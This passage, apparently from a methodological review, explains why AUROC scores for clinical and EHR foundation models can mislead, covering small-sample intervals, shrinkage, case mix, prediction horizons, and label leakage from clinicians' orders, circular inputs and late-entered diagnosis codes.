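The interval has no width because the bootstrap only resamples the original 18 records. It draws 18 records with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all, and calculates the AUROC. It repeats this 1,000 times and reports the range that holds the middle 95% of the results. If everyone who died scored above everyone who survived, the same is true in every redrawn sample, and the AUROC is 1 each time. On the ECMO task, PRISM misranked five of the 81 pairs, and the interval for its "Yes" probability runs from 0.79 to 1.00.

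The standard error formula fails in the same way, because every term is zero when A is 1. Hanley and McNeil note that estimates become skewed as the true AUROC approaches 1, and they point to exact, asymmetric intervals for such cases. Under their exponential model, a prediction model with a true AUROC of 0.90 would separate nine positives from nine negatives perfectly about one time in ten, and one with a true AUROC of 0.95 would do so about three times in ten. The benchmark's own model scored 0.942 on in-hospital death, and with so few deaths, PRISM's 1.000 is weak evidence that PRISM is better.

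A perfect score from a few patients can pass a test meant to exclude lucky results. Shafiq and colleagues count the tasks on which the lower end of the 95% interval is above 0.80, and PRISM passes on 1,145 of 1,443. The rule is generally sensible because small samples usually produce wide intervals, but a perfectly separated task always passes. In-hospital death therefore passes and ECMO does not, although both have the same number of records.

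### Diagnoses at 1.00 and 0.28

In eight of the 23 ICD-10 chapters, PRISM's best diagnosis also had an AUROC of 1.000. Rare codes can easily reach that value. If codes had 12 positives, 12 negatives and a true AUROC of 0.95, about 18% would score exactly 1.

The lowest score, 0.28 for a neoplasm code, probably comes from a handful of patients too. AUROC can take only a limited number of values in a small sample. Ranking 7 of 25 pairs correctly (five positives and five negatives) gives 0.28, as does ranking 28 of 100 (ten of each), though larger classes can also produce it. Random guessing would give 0.28 or less about 15% of the time with five of each and about 5% with ten of each.

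Bad luck probably isn't the only reason for the low score, though. If PRISM's true AUROC on this code were 0.889, its mean for neoplasms, a score of 0.28 would be more than five standard errors below that, even with only five patients who had the event and five who didn't. PRISM probably predicts this code poorly, and the sample was probably unlucky too.

Shafiq and colleagues report that eight diagnoses had AUROCs below 0.60, all of them symptom-based or psychiatric, and again attribute this to missing signal in the laboratory results and ECGs. The neoplasm code is neither symptom-based nor psychiatric, but its AUROC of 0.28 uses PRISM's probability of "Yes", while the count of eight uses PRISM's classifier. By the "Yes" probability, six chapters have at least one diagnosis below 0.60, including neoplasms, respiratory diseases and musculoskeletal diseases.

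If the paper's description of the eight is right, the neoplasm code must have scored at least 0.60 with the classifier. The two outputs would then differ by at least 0.32 on the same patients, even though their means are nearly equal. A gap this large is much more likely with ten patients than with a thousand.

Given the class counts, chance probably also contributed to the eight low scores. With 12 positives, 12 negatives and a true AUROC of 0.75, the standard error is 0.10, and about 7% of scores would fall below 0.60. However, the chapters for symptoms and mental disorders contain only 242 of the diagnoses, about one in six, so chance alone is very unlikely to have put all eight low scores there. Most likely, these diagnoses had low true AUROCs because of weak signal, and sampling error pushed some of their scores below 0.60.

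### Moving extreme scores towards the mean

Random-effects pooling is a statistical method that separates real differences between tasks from sampling error. It assumes that the true AUROCs vary around a common mean with variance τ², and it estimates τ² from the part of the observed spread that sampling error does not explain. Analysts can then adjust each score:

Adjusted AUROC = w × observed AUROC + (1 − w) × mean,  where w = τ² / (τ² + SE²)

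Shrinkage moves each score towards the mean, and it moves less precise scores further. The table shows the effect when the mean is 0.85, τ is 0.06 and each task has 10,000 negatives.

| Observed AUROC | Positives | Standard error | Weight w | Adjusted AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 10 | 0.077 | 0.38 | 0.91 |
| 0.60 | 10 | 0.077 | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| 0.60 | 100 | 0.024 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| 0.60 | 1,000 | 0.008 | 0.98 | 0.60 |

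These standard errors assume an AUROC of 0.85 for every task. If analysts instead calculated each standard error from the observed score, the task at 1.00 would have a standard error of zero and a weight of 1, so its score would stay at 1.00. Using PRISM's zero-width bootstrap interval would cause the same problem.

Shrinkage makes scores more accurate on average, but it can make an individual score worse. If a rare code really is much harder to predict than the others, shrinkage would pull its score too close to the mean.

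Shrinkage changes AUROCs less when the tasks differ more. Yang, Vrettos and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of System 1 Models in Medicine*, used random-effects pooling to estimate mean AUROCs for groups of medical tasks, such as exam questions and image reading, using models that return a probability for each possible answer without writing any text. On nine tasks that involved reading 3D CT or MRI scans, the best model for each task had a pooled mean AUROC of 0.69 (95% interval 0.60 to 0.79). This interval implies a standard deviation of about 0.145 between tasks. The smallest task had 81 cases, which would give a standard error of about 0.06 if half were positive. Most of the spread therefore reflects real differences between tasks, and shrinkage would change these scores little.

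### Minimum class sizes

A simpler safeguard is to leave out tasks with too few patients in the smaller class. For their randomly generated tasks, Pollet and McDermott required at least 150 positives and 150 negatives in the test data. They lowered the minimum to 40 for the expert-written tasks, whose narrower definitions leave fewer patients. They based these limits on a rule of thumb in which N is the size of the smaller class:

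SE ≲ 1 / (2√N)

This gives a standard error of 0.041 for 150 patients and 0.079 for 40. The rule is cautious because it treats each patient in the smaller class as a coin toss, although AUROC compares that patient with everyone in the other class. At an AUROC of 0.85 with many negatives, Hanley and McNeil's formula gives about half those values, 0.020 and 0.038. The circulatory failure task on MIMIC-IV, with 45 positives, only just met the lower minimum. The best model scored 0.901, with a standard error of about 0.03, so its 95% interval is roughly 0.84 to 0.96.

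Five of PRISM's 15 non-diagnosis tasks would not meet the minimum of 40 positives: cardiac arrest (about 34), severe lack of oxygen (27), inotropes (13 or 14), ECMO (about nine), and in-hospital death (about nine). When Shafiq and colleagues later tested PRISM on emergency visits at Stanford, they required only five positives per task. With five positives and five negatives, an AUROC of 0.85 has a standard error of 0.13.

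## How the choice of patients and time window changes the score

AUROC measures how well a model ranks positives above negatives, so it depends on which patients are the negatives. It is usually easier to rank a patient with heart failure above a healthy 20-year-old than above an 80-year-old with another heart disease. The same model would therefore get different scores in a general clinic and in a heart clinic. A larger test set would reduce sampling error but would not remove this difference.

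### Pairs within and between groups

Suppose a cohort has 1,000 older patients with a 9% risk of some event and 1,000 younger patients with a 1% risk. On average, 90 older and 10 younger patients will have the event. A model whose only input is the age group gives every older patient the same high score and every younger patient the same low score. The 100 positives and 1,900 negatives make 190,000 pairs:

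| Positive | Negative | Pairs | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older | Older | 90 × 910 = 81,900 | tie |
| Older | Younger | 90 × 990 = 89,100 | positive |
| Younger | Older | 10 × 910 = 9,100 | negative |
| Younger | Younger | 10 × 990 = 9,900 | tie |

With ties counted as half, the AUROC is (89,100 + 45,900) / 190,000, or 0.71. Within each age group, however, every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.50 and a doctor cannot use the model to judge which of two older patients is at greater risk.

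The same split works for any model and any way of grouping patients:

AUROC = w × (AUROC on pairs within groups) + (1 − w) × (AUROC on pairs between groups)

Here w is the share of pairs in which both patients belong to the same group. In the example, w is 0.48, and the model has an AUROC of 0.50 on pairs within groups and 0.91 on pairs between them. If a better model had an AUROC of 0.70 within each age group and still scored every older patient above every younger one, its overall AUROC would be 0.81.

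The more groups there are, the smaller w becomes. With twelve groups of equal size and prevalence, only one pair in twelve has both people in the same group. If the groups are combinations of sex and age, most of the overall AUROC comes from comparing people of different ages or sexes.

Whether those comparisons should count depends on how a hospital would use the model. Differences in risk between age groups are useful if the hospital is choosing which of all its patients to invite for a test. They don't help a doctor in a clinic for older people, and any doctor already knows a patient's age without a model.

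### Pregnancy, breast cancer and dementia

Some diagnoses occur almost entirely in one group of patients. Suppose every positive belongs to a group that makes up a share f of the negatives. A model that only identifies the group scores every positive above the negatives outside the group and level with those inside it. Counting ties as half, its AUROC is 1 − f/2.

Shafiq and colleagues report that PRISM's test patients included 3,329 women and 3,027 men. For a condition that only women have, sex alone would therefore give an AUROC of about 0.74. Adding age would raise the score further for pregnancy codes. Of the 6,356 patients, 1,028 were under 40. If half of those were women, women under 40 made up about 8% of the patients, and a model that did nothing but identify this group would get an AUROC of about 0.96 on a pregnancy code. This assumes that all the pregnant patients were under 40.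 If some were older, the score would be a little lower.

Age and sex could account for most of PRISM's average AUROC of 0.983 on its three pregnancy codes, which Shafiq and colleagues attribute to laboratory results. The 38 laboratory measures for which they list normal ranges do not include a pregnancy test, although the list may not cover every input. Pregnancy changes some routine results, such as haemoglobin, so laboratory data could still have contributed. Researchers could find out how much by calculating the AUROC only among women under 40, since sex cannot distinguish between these patients and age is much less informative.

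In the study by Lopez Alcaraz and colleagues, the benchmark's own model scored an AUROC of 0.854 for female breast cancer. About 48% of the pairs match a woman who has the disease with a man who doesn't. If the model ranked all of those pairs correctly, its AUROC among women would have to be about 0.72 to give 0.854 overall, and higher if it ranked some of them incorrectly. The model therefore seems to use more than sex to predict breast cancer, though age may explain part of its performance among women, and the test set should contain only about 21 cases.

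Age alone could produce a high AUROC for dementia. The same model scored 0.857 on unspecified dementia and 0.851 on Alzheimer's disease. Suppose that 45% of the patients with dementia were 85 or older, 45% were 70 to 84, and 10% were 55 to 69. Given the ages of PRISM's test patients, who come from the same test set, a model using only five broad age bands would score about 0.82. This age distribution is an assumption, but a plausible one, and it leaves less than 0.04 for the ECG, laboratory results and vital signs to explain.

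Age matters less for PRISM's overall average. When Shafiq and colleagues scored each of the five age bands separately, the results averaged about 0.90, compared with 0.909 for all patients together. The overall average gives equal weight to four groups of tasks, three of which are about deterioration, intensive care and death, so age could have a large effect on particular diagnoses without changing the average much.

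### What Delphi-2M adds to age and sex

Shmatko and colleagues compared people only with others of the same sex and five-year age group, so Delphi-2M's average AUROC of about 0.76 mostly excludes the effect of age and sex. A model that used only age and sex would score close to 0.5 on this measure, though it could score slightly higher for diseases that become much more common across a five-year age group. If the rate of a disease doubles from the youngest to the oldest in the group and ages are evenly spread, age alone gives an AUROC of 0.56.

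The researchers also compared Delphi-2M with predictions from age and sex. They gave it about 63,600 people's records up to age 60 and simulated one future for each person. In the first simulated year, about 17% of Delphi-2M's predicted diagnoses were correct, compared with 12–13% for the age-and-sex baseline. After 20 years, Delphi-2M's figure had fallen below 14%.

A gain of four or five percentage points in the simulation and an AUROC of 0.76 measure different things, so their sizes can't be compared directly. AUROC measures how often people who develop a disease have higher predicted rates than people who don't. The simulation counts a disease as correct only if it appears in a single randomly generated future. Even a model that predicted everyone's risk perfectly would often miss, because a person with a 10% risk will usually not get the disease.

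The benefit of using medical history also differs between diseases. For asthma and arthrosis (wear of the joints), Delphi-2M's predicted rates stay close to the average for a person's age and sex, so medical history adds little. Its predictions for septicaemia (a severe infection of the blood) and death vary widely among people of the same age and sex.

### Case mix

Age and sex are only part of a cohort's case mix, the make-up that determines how different its patients are from one another. EveryQuery provides a good example. It is an EHR foundation model, meaning that it learns from many patients' records and can then be applied to many tasks. Its input is a patient's history together with a structured question, such as whether a given code will appear within 30 days, and its output is a probability. Chandak, Kondas and colleagues (2026), in *EveryQuery*, trained one version on the records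 of a large academic medical centre and used it to predict death after outpatient visits:

| Outpatients | Deaths within 1 year | AUROC | Deaths within 5 years | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 1.0% | 0.921 | 2.8% | 0.887 |
| With heart failure | 4.9% | 0.817 | 16.8% | 0.773 |
| With type 2 diabetes | – | – | 12.1% | 0.813 |

The first two rows both show the same model predicting death within a year at the same hospital, but the AUROC is 0.10 lower among patients with heart failure. The AUROC of a second model in the study, which simulates patients' futures as Comet does, fell by a similar amount, from 0.855 to 0.744. In the general cohort, many of the patients who survive the year are healthy, and a model can easily rank them below those who die. Restricting the cohort to people with heart failure removes those easy comparisons.

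A simple statistical model shows how large this effect can be. Assume that the scores follow a bell curve among the positives and another among the negatives, that both curves have the same standard deviation, and that their means are d standard deviations apart. The difference between the scores of a random positive and a random negative then has a mean of d and a standard deviation of √2, measured in the same units. AUROC is the probability that this difference is above zero:

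AUROC = Φ(d/√2)

Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. AUROC is 0.76 when d is 1, 0.86 when d is 1.5 and 0.92 when d is 2.

Suppose the predicted risks are correct and each score is the logarithm of the patient's odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the predicted risk. The positives' curve is then the negatives' curve reweighted by the odds. For a bell curve with standard deviation σ, this reweighting raises the mean by σ² and leaves the width unchanged. The means are therefore σ²/σ = σ standard deviations apart, so d = σ. Under these assumptions, a model can get a high AUROC only if patients differ widely in predicted risk.

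By this formula, an AUROC of 0.921 corresponds to a σ of 2.0, and 0.817 to a σ of 1.3. These figures are rough because real scores don't follow bell curves exactly. They suggest that predicted risks vary much less among patients with heart failure than among outpatients in general. This smaller spread is enough to lower the AUROC even if the predictions are equally accurate in both cohorts.

The fall of 0.10 is also about as large as the gap between PRISM (0.925) and the best of Pollet and McDermott's models (0.830) on starting a vasopressor. Differences in patients could therefore explain that whole gap, though they may not.

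PRISM's AUROC fell with age, from 0.928 among patients under 40 to 0.868 among those aged 85 and over. Over the same age range, the share of positive test records rose from 27% to 60%. Shafiq and colleagues say this pattern is consistent with differences in case mix but does not establish the cause.

### Correcting for case mix

When a model scores lower at a new hospital, statisticians can estimate how much of the fall is due to case mix. They take the model's predicted risks for the new patients, assume that these risks are correct, and calculate the AUROC to expect:

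Expected AUROC = Σ pᵢ(1 − pⱼ)cᵢⱼ / Σ pᵢ(1 − pⱼ)

Both sums run over all ordered pairs of different patients i and j. The product pᵢ(1 − pⱼ) is the probability that i has the event and j does not. The value of cᵢⱼ is 1 if i has the higher predicted risk, ½ if the risks are equal and 0 if i has the lower risk.

If the model that uses only age group, with risks of 9% and 1%, is applied at a hospital with 1,800 older and 200 younger patients, its expected AUROC falls from 0.71 to 0.55 because most pairs now consist of two older patients. If the observed AUROC is also 0.55, case mix explains the whole fall. If it is 0.50, case mix explains the fall to 0.55, and the remaining 0.05 suggests either that age group predicts the event less well at the new hospital or that there is sampling error.

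This correction only covers differences that affect the predicted risks. If the new patients are also more alike in a trait that is not an input to the model, such as frailty, the correction will not account for it.

### Longer horizons

The horizon also determines who counts as positive. For death, AUROC usually falls as the horizon gets longer. The table shows this for PRISM and the benchmark's own model among emergency patients, and for EveryQuery among MIMIC-IV patients 24 hours after admission to intensive care:

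| Death within | Deaths in the MDS-ED dataset | PRISM | MDS-ED's model | EveryQuery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 816 | 0.982 | 0.960 | 0.959 |
| 7 days | 2,273 | 0.942 | 0.943 | – |
| 28 days | 5,150 | 0.922 | 0.912 | 0.874 |
| 90 days | 9,297 | 0.897 | 0.895 | 0.849 |
| 180 days | 12,839 | 0.876 | 0.889 | – |
| 365 days | 17,756 | 0.878 | 0.877 | 0.831 |

PRISM's one-day score comes from only 97 test records and has a 95% interval of 0.954 to 0.998. Even so, the overall decline is too large to be due to chance. The small rise between 180 and 365 days is well within sampling error.

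People who die within a day of reaching the emergency department are often visibly very ill when they arrive. In one of Shafiq and colleagues' examples, the patient's lactate was five times the upper limit of normal, a sign that tissues lack oxygen. Fewer than one in twenty of the deaths within a year happened on the first day. Some of the other patients who died were fairly well at the index time and died months later of a chronic disease or a new problem. Shafiq and colleagues likewise attribute the decline to chronic disease, which over longer periods matters more than a patient's condition on arrival.

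Other events need not follow this pattern. EveryQuery's AUROC for predicting emergency visits by general outpatients rose from 0.662 with a 30-day horizon to 0.728 with a one-year horizon. For discharge from intensive care, it barely changed, from 0.798 at one day to 0.782 at seven. On the same discharge tasks, the AUROC of the model that simulates futures rose from 0.564 to 0.710, so the effect of the horizon can also depend on the model.

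A longer horizon can raise AUROC. Suppose the yearly risk stays constant at 9% for the older group and 1% for the younger group. After one year, most high-risk patients are still negatives because they have not yet had the event, and the model that uses only the age group has an AUROC of 0.71. After ten years, 61% of the older patients and 10% of the younger ones have had the event, so the negatives are mainly low-risk patients and the AUROC rises to 0.78. This could help explain the result for emergency visits, if some people tend to need emergency care year after year.

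For many outcomes, though, changing the horizon also changes the cohort. On most tasks other than predicting death, Chandak and colleagues excluded patients who died or whose records ended within the horizon. The one-year emergency task therefore leaves out people who died in months two to twelve, while the 30-day task can include them. A hospital could not apply this exclusion because it does not know at the index time who will die.

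A longer horizon also differs from a longer gap between the index time and the event, like the ten-year gap that lowered Delphi-2M's average. With such a gap, the model has to predict distant events without recent information, whereas a one-year horizon that starts at the index time still includes events from the first day.

### Randomly generated and clinical tasks

The choice of patients and time window probably also explains much of why Pollet and McDermott's best model, MEDS-Tab-large, averaged 0.951 on the ten randomly generated MIMIC-IV tasks but 0.860 on the ten clinical ones. Unlike the generated tasks, the clinical ones exclude, where appropriate, patients who are already in the state to be predicted.

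Leaving those patients in can raise AUROC considerably. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients already receive a treatment, and 45 of them will have another record of it within the horizon. Of the other 950, only 19 will start it. A model gives all current users the same score, higher than anyone else's, and has an AUROC of 0.70 among the other patients. Its AUROC for the whole cohort is 0.91, because most positives are current users and most negatives are not. If researchers exclude the current users, the same model's AUROC falls to 0.70.

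One of the generated tasks was to predict whether a period of invasive ventilation (breathing by machine through a tube) would end within 30 days. Patients already on a ventilator at the index time are very likely to be positive, and most other patients will never need one. MEDS-Tab-large scored 0.978 on this task but 0.876 on the clinical ventilation task, which has a 12-hour horizon and covers patients who have been in intensive care for 24 hours. Only 1.2% of patients in the clinical task were positive, which suggests that the cohort excluded people who were already on a ventilator.

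The gap of 0.091 between the two averages does not measure the effect of exclusion alone, because the tasks differ in several other ways:

- **Patients and index times.** Most of the clinical MIMIC-IV tasks start at a fixed time after admission to hospital or intensive care. The generated tasks draw on a much wider range of patients and moments.
- **Events.** Several clinical tasks require a laboratory value to cross a limit, such as a low sodium level. Some generated tasks only require that a test takes place.
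- **Horizons.** Seven of the ten clinical tasks have horizons of 48 hours or less, while five of the ten generated ones have horizons of 30 days or more.
- **Number of positives.** The clinical tasks can have fewer positives. In the test data, this makes the average less precise but does not push it up or down. In the training data, however, it can make a model worse.

On NWICU, MEDS-Tab-large averaged 0.845 on the generated tasks and 0.818 on the clinical ones, a gap of only 0.027. Most NWICU patients, unlike most MIMIC-IV patients, had been in intensive care, so even a randomly generated task on NWICU mostly compares seriously ill people with one another. This may partly explain the small gap.

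Both sets of NWICU tasks include death within 90 days, so the event and the horizon are the same. MEDS-Tab-large scored 0.877 on the generated version and 0.828 on the clinical one. The clinical version starts when a patient leaves hospital alive, so it excludes everyone who died during the stay, including many of the patients whose deaths were easiest to predict. Researchers would have to score the same model on the same task with and without patients who are already in the target state to isolate the effect of excluding them.

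## When the record reveals care already under way

Excluding patients who already have a disease or take a drug does not remove every trace of care from the data. An EHR records what clinicians did as well as their patients' condition. For example, clinicians order a blood culture because they suspect an infection, and enter a diabetes code after the diagnosis has been made. A model can therefore get a high AUROC by detecting a decision that a clinician has already made.

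Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, tested how well traces of care already under way can predict outcomes. They trained models on 42.9 million hospital admissions, using only demographic data, information available at admission and charges from the first day. A charge shows that a clinician ordered a test, but not the result. The AUROC was 0.89 for death in hospital, 0.82 for a long stay and 0.71 for readmission within 30 days, close to published results for models that use the full record. Full-record models could reach similar scores by relying on clinicians' orders, though this study doesn't prove that they do.

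Traces of care already under way are leakage if they reveal the label and would not yet be in the record when a hospital used the model. The same order can therefore be leakage for one use and a proper input for another, depending on when the hospital wants the prediction.

### Refills and first prescriptions

Most people who take a drug for a chronic disease will get it again, so counting refills raises AUROC in the same way as leaving current users in the cohort. Suppose 95% of patients who get a drug at their next visit had it in the past year, as did 3% of those who don't. A yes-or-no rule that only checks for a prescription in the past year then has an AUROC of 0.96, the average of its sensitivity (0.95) and specificity (0.97). Among patients who have not had the drug in the past year, the rule's AUROC is 0.5, so it can't predict who will start.

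In *Enhancing Antidiabetic Drug Selection Using Transformers*, Kurasawa, Waki and colleagues (2025) tested how well a model predicted the next prescription of each of 44 diabetes drugs, including refills. The model used the past year's prescriptions, age, sex and laboratory results, and its mean AUROC was 0.988. They don't report a separate result for patients starting a drug for the first time.

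Most metformin prescriptions in their test data were refills. The data contain 1,361 metformin prescriptions for 297 patients, all from 2022. At most 297 of these can be a patient's first of the year, so at least 1,064 (78%) followed another metformin prescription that was available to the model. The true share of refills is probably higher, since many patients must have been taking metformin before 2022.

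The study aimed to help non-specialists choose diabetes drugs. The most informative test for that purpose would cover visits at which the doctor started or changed a drug, and the AUROC on those visits could be much lower than the reported one. Only one drug, an insulin introduced in 2020, missed the researchers' target of 0.95, which they attribute to a lack of training examples. Its AUROC doesn't measure how well the model predicts first prescriptions either, because at least 45 of the drug's 58 test prescriptions were repeats.

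Some models copy old prescriptions by design. *Conditional Generation Net for Medication Recommendation* (2022) describes a model that compares the current visit with the patient's earlier ones and can copy drugs prescribed at a similar visit. Copying is reasonable if the aim is a complete medication list, most of which may stay the same, but it cannot help predict a drug the patient has never taken.

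### Repeated diagnoses at NYU Langone

Chronic diagnoses recur in the same way, so a patient's dementia code tends to reappear at later visits. If researchers judge a model on every code it predicts for a patient's next visit, it gets credit for repeating diagnoses that are already in its input. Rajamohan, Gao and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *Foundation Models for Clinical Records at Health System Scale*, using records of 1.29 million patients from NYU Langone Health, a hospital system in New York. They trained a model with about 1.6 billion parameters to predict all the codes of a patient's next visit.

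Their correction changes the training. The model's loss, the penalty for wrong predictions that training tries to reduce, gives less weight to a code that the patient has had before. For a code that does occur at the next visit, the weight is

w = max(δᶜ, w_min),

where c is the number of earlier occurrences, δ is a decay factor of at most 1, and w_min is a lower limit. With δ = 0.5, a first occurrence has a weight of 1, a second 0.5 and a fourth 0.125, unless the lower limit is higher. Codes that do not occur keep a weight of 1. The model therefore gains less from repeating old diagnoses and relatively more from predicting new ones.

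The researchers also introduced a measure called the on-time rate:

On-time rate = patients correctly flagged at or before the first recorded diagnosis / all patients correctly flagged

If a model flags 100 patients with dementia at some point, but only 40 of them by the time of their first dementia code, its on-time rate is 0.40. It flagged the other 60 only after the diagnosis was in the record.

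A stronger penalty on repeats raised the on-time rate but lowered overall precision and recall. The on-time rate was highest at δ = 0.25 for dementia and at the strongest penalty tested for pancreatic cancer. Choosing a model by overall precision and recall would therefore have favoured one that was worse at early prediction. Rajamohan and colleagues chose δ = 0.5 as a compromise. They demonstrated the effect only in precision and recall, so the study does not show how much repeated codes raise AUROC.

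To limit their AUROC tests to first onsets, they excluded patients whose input already contained a code for the disease. They also excluded patients whose first code came within a year after the index time, to reduce the risk that the model was detecting a diagnosis in progress. The AUROC was 0.814 with a two-year horizon and 0.781 with a five-year horizon for dementia, and 0.724 and 0.693 for osteoarthritis of the knee. When making a prediction, a hospital could apply the first exclusion but not the second, which depends on codes recorded later.

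### Tests and drugs ordered on suspicion

The record may show that clinicians suspect a condition before they first diagnose it. A doctor who suspects sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, may order a blood culture and a lactate test and start antibiotics before anyone enters a diagnosis code. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* uses antibiotics for sepsis as an example of treatment that leaks the label.

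These orders can be a problem even when their timestamps are correct. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes them from information that was unavailable at the index time. They are proper inputs if a hospital wants to rank patients whom doctors already suspect of having sepsis, but if it wants a warning before anyone suspects sepsis, the orders will not yet exist for the patients who matter most.

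One remedy is to score only predictions made before the first sign that clinicians suspect the condition, such as an order for a culture, lactate test or antibiotic. An early version of the Epic Sepsis Model, a commercial warning system, had an AUROC of 0.62 for predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis, but 0.47 for those made before the first evidence of treatment planning. The AUROC of an updated version barely changed in a similar test. Yang, Jiao and colleagues warn against treating such a drop as a measure of what clinicians' judgement contributed, because the cut-off also changes which patients are included and the prevalence of sepsis among them. The cut-off may also come too late, because a doctor may have been worried for hours before ordering anything.

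Staff who suspect a condition also measure blood pressure or temperature more often, so removing the orders from the input still leaves signs of their suspicion. Similarly, according to *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction* (2026), progress notes written before the formal discharge may mention plans to send the patient home. Deleting the discharge summary and the word "discharge" would still leave indirect signs, such as a note about arranging transport.

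The choice of index time can have the same effect. *Challenges and recommendations for Electronic Health Records data extraction and preparation* (2025) gives the example of predicting death at the moment staff disconnect a ventilator because the family has decided to withdraw care. The model would probably be right, but the staff would already know the outcome.

### Inputs that define the label

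Researchers often define a disease by a test result, a drug or an earlier diagnosis. If the model also receives that information as an input, it can reconstruct the definition instead of predicting the disease. *Evaluating Reliability in Machine Learning Models for Early Chronic Kidney Disease Prediction* (2026), a systematic review, found several studies that used as inputs creatinine or the filtration rate calculated from it, both of which help define the disease.

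A prediction is circular when the same measurement serves as both the input and the label. An earlier measurement can be legitimate evidence. In Pollet and McDermott's kidney injury task, for instance, a creatinine result from the first day in intensive care can help predict kidney injury over the next 48 hours, provided the patient does not already have it.

Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026), in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, measured the effect of removing suspect inputs step by step. Their data are not EHRs but the answers of 442,067 people to a 2022 US telephone survey. The label was whether a person reported ever having had a heart attack, as 5.7% did. The researchers trained ten models, from logistic regression to large pretrained models for tables:

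| Inputs | Number of inputs | AUROC, lowest to highest of ten models |
|---|---|---|
| All | 39 | 0.891–0.893 |
| Without angina or coronary heart disease, and without chest CT | 37 | 0.840–0.844 |
| Also without stroke | 36 | 0.831–0.836 |
| Only items that people can report without a clinician's findings | 15 | 0.818–0.823 |

Removing two inputs, a diagnosis of angina or coronary heart disease and a history of a chest CT scan, lowered every model's AUROC by 0.049 to 0.051. Doctors often make that diagnosis or order that scan because of a heart attack. With all 39 inputs, the best and worst models differed by only 0.003, so including those two inputs affected AUROC far more than the choice of model did.

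However, some of the 0.05 drop may come from losing a real risk factor rather than from removing leakage. Angina can precede a heart attack by years, and asking whether someone has ever had each condition does not establish which came first. The task also differs from forecasting because the heart attack had already happened and the person knew about it.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *CardioMeta*, made a similar comparison for diabetes, high blood pressure and cardiovascular disease. They trained their models on 18,742 participants in NHANES, a US survey that includes physical examinations and blood tests, and tested them on 8,914 participants from a later period. They counted participants as having diabetes, for example, if they reported a diagnosis, took a diabetes drug, or had high fasting glucose or high HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over recent months. In the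 main analysis, the researchers predicted each disease without the inputs that defined it.

CardioMeta's mean AUROC over the three conditions was 0.839 without those inputs and 0.899 with them. LightGBM, a widely used method based on decision trees, rose from 0.832 to 0.902. All seven models that the researchers tested both ways gained between 0.060 and 0.072. CardioMeta ranked first without the defining inputs and third with them, though the differences among the top three were small.

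This comparison may understate how much circular inputs can raise AUROC. The label for cardiovascular disease consists entirely of reported diagnoses, so a model given all of them could score 1.0 on that condition. The mean of about 0.90 suggests that the models lacked or did not fully use some parts of the definitions. Like the heart attack study, the comparison covers diseases people already had, not future ones.

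### Codes entered after the event

Hospitals usually finalise diagnosis codes after a patient leaves, so the codes are unsuitable as inputs for predicting something that happens during the same stay. They can still serve as labels, because a label is supposed to come from after the time of prediction.

In *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied 422,534 admissions from MIMIC-IV. They trained three kinds of model to predict death in hospital using only the diagnosis codes from the same stay, and the AUROCs were between 0.971 and 0.976. The codes most strongly associated with death included cardiac arrest, brain death and palliative care, which often enter the record when a patient is dying or has died.

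Some less obvious codes were also informative, such as the one for superficial injury to the cornea, which was among the twenty most important inputs of one model. Ramadan and colleagues suggest that staff take the time to document a scratched eye when the patient has no worse problem, so the code may be a sign of stability.

They also reviewed 100 prediction studies that used MIMIC-IV or its predecessor. Of the 92 that predicted an event within the same stay, 37 (40.2%) used diagnosis codes as inputs, although the documentation of both databases warns against this. They did not measure how much the codes raised each study's AUROC.

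Inputs other than diagnosis codes can also arrive too late. *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* (2026) predicts death from data on the first 48 hours in intensive care. One input in an earlier version was the total length of the intensive care stay, which nobody knows until the stay ends. The researchers found this error, removed the input and replaced their previous results.

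Ramadan and colleagues recommend using the time the EHR stored each item, because other timestamps may refer to an event that staff recorded later. A present-on-admission flag does not solve the problem, because coders assign it after the diagnosis code. Codes for chronic conditions carried over from earlier visits are generally safe to use.

### Recorded and measured disease

Diagnosis codes can also be inaccurate labels. A patient without a code may have the disease undiagnosed, and a new code may refer to a disease that began years earlier. Researchers can rarely measure these errors in ordinary EHRs, because doctors mostly test people they already suspect of being ill.

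UK Biobank offers a way around the problem because its staff took blood from participants at enrolment, whether or not a doctor saw a reason to. Jeong, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Is Not the Disease*, compared these results with the medical records of 186,449 participants. They counted any earlier diagnosis as a record, as well as relevant drugs for diabetes and anaemia:

| Condition, by blood test | People in the disease range | No record at enrolment | Of these, recorded within five years |
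|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 6,663 | 1,245 (19%) | 81% |
| Reduced kidney function | 1,967 | 628 (32%) | 55% |
| Anaemia | 7,600 | 4,694 (62%) | 31% |

Diagnoses were often recorded slowly, even after a family doctor had found an abnormal value. Within a year of their first abnormal result, 81% of people with diabetes-range blood sugar had a recorded diagnosis, compared with 37% of those with abnormal kidney function and 38% of those with anaemia-range results. However, a single result in the disease range does not establish a diagnosis, and a doctor may reasonably decide that a borderline value doesn't need one.

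Because of this delay, a model that predicts new diabetes codes over a short horizon is partly detecting disease that is already present. Of the people whose first diabetes record came within a year after enrolment, 48% already had an HbA1c in the diabetes range at enrolment, compared with 13% of those first recorded two to five years after enrolment. Delphi-2M learned from diagnosis dates in the same cohort, so some of its predictions probably reflect existing disease too.

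Missing diagnoses have a surprisingly small effect on AUROC if they occur at random. Suppose a share m of the recorded negatives actually have the disease. Then

Observed AUROC = (1 − m) × A + m × B,

where A is the AUROC against people who are truly free of the disease and B is the AUROC against the missed cases. If the missed cases resemble the recorded ones, B is 0.5. For diabetes, m was about 0.75%, so a true AUROC of 0.85 would appear as 0.847. For anaemia, m was about 3%, and it would appear as 0.84. A high AUROC on recorded diagnoses is thus no evidence that the records are complete.

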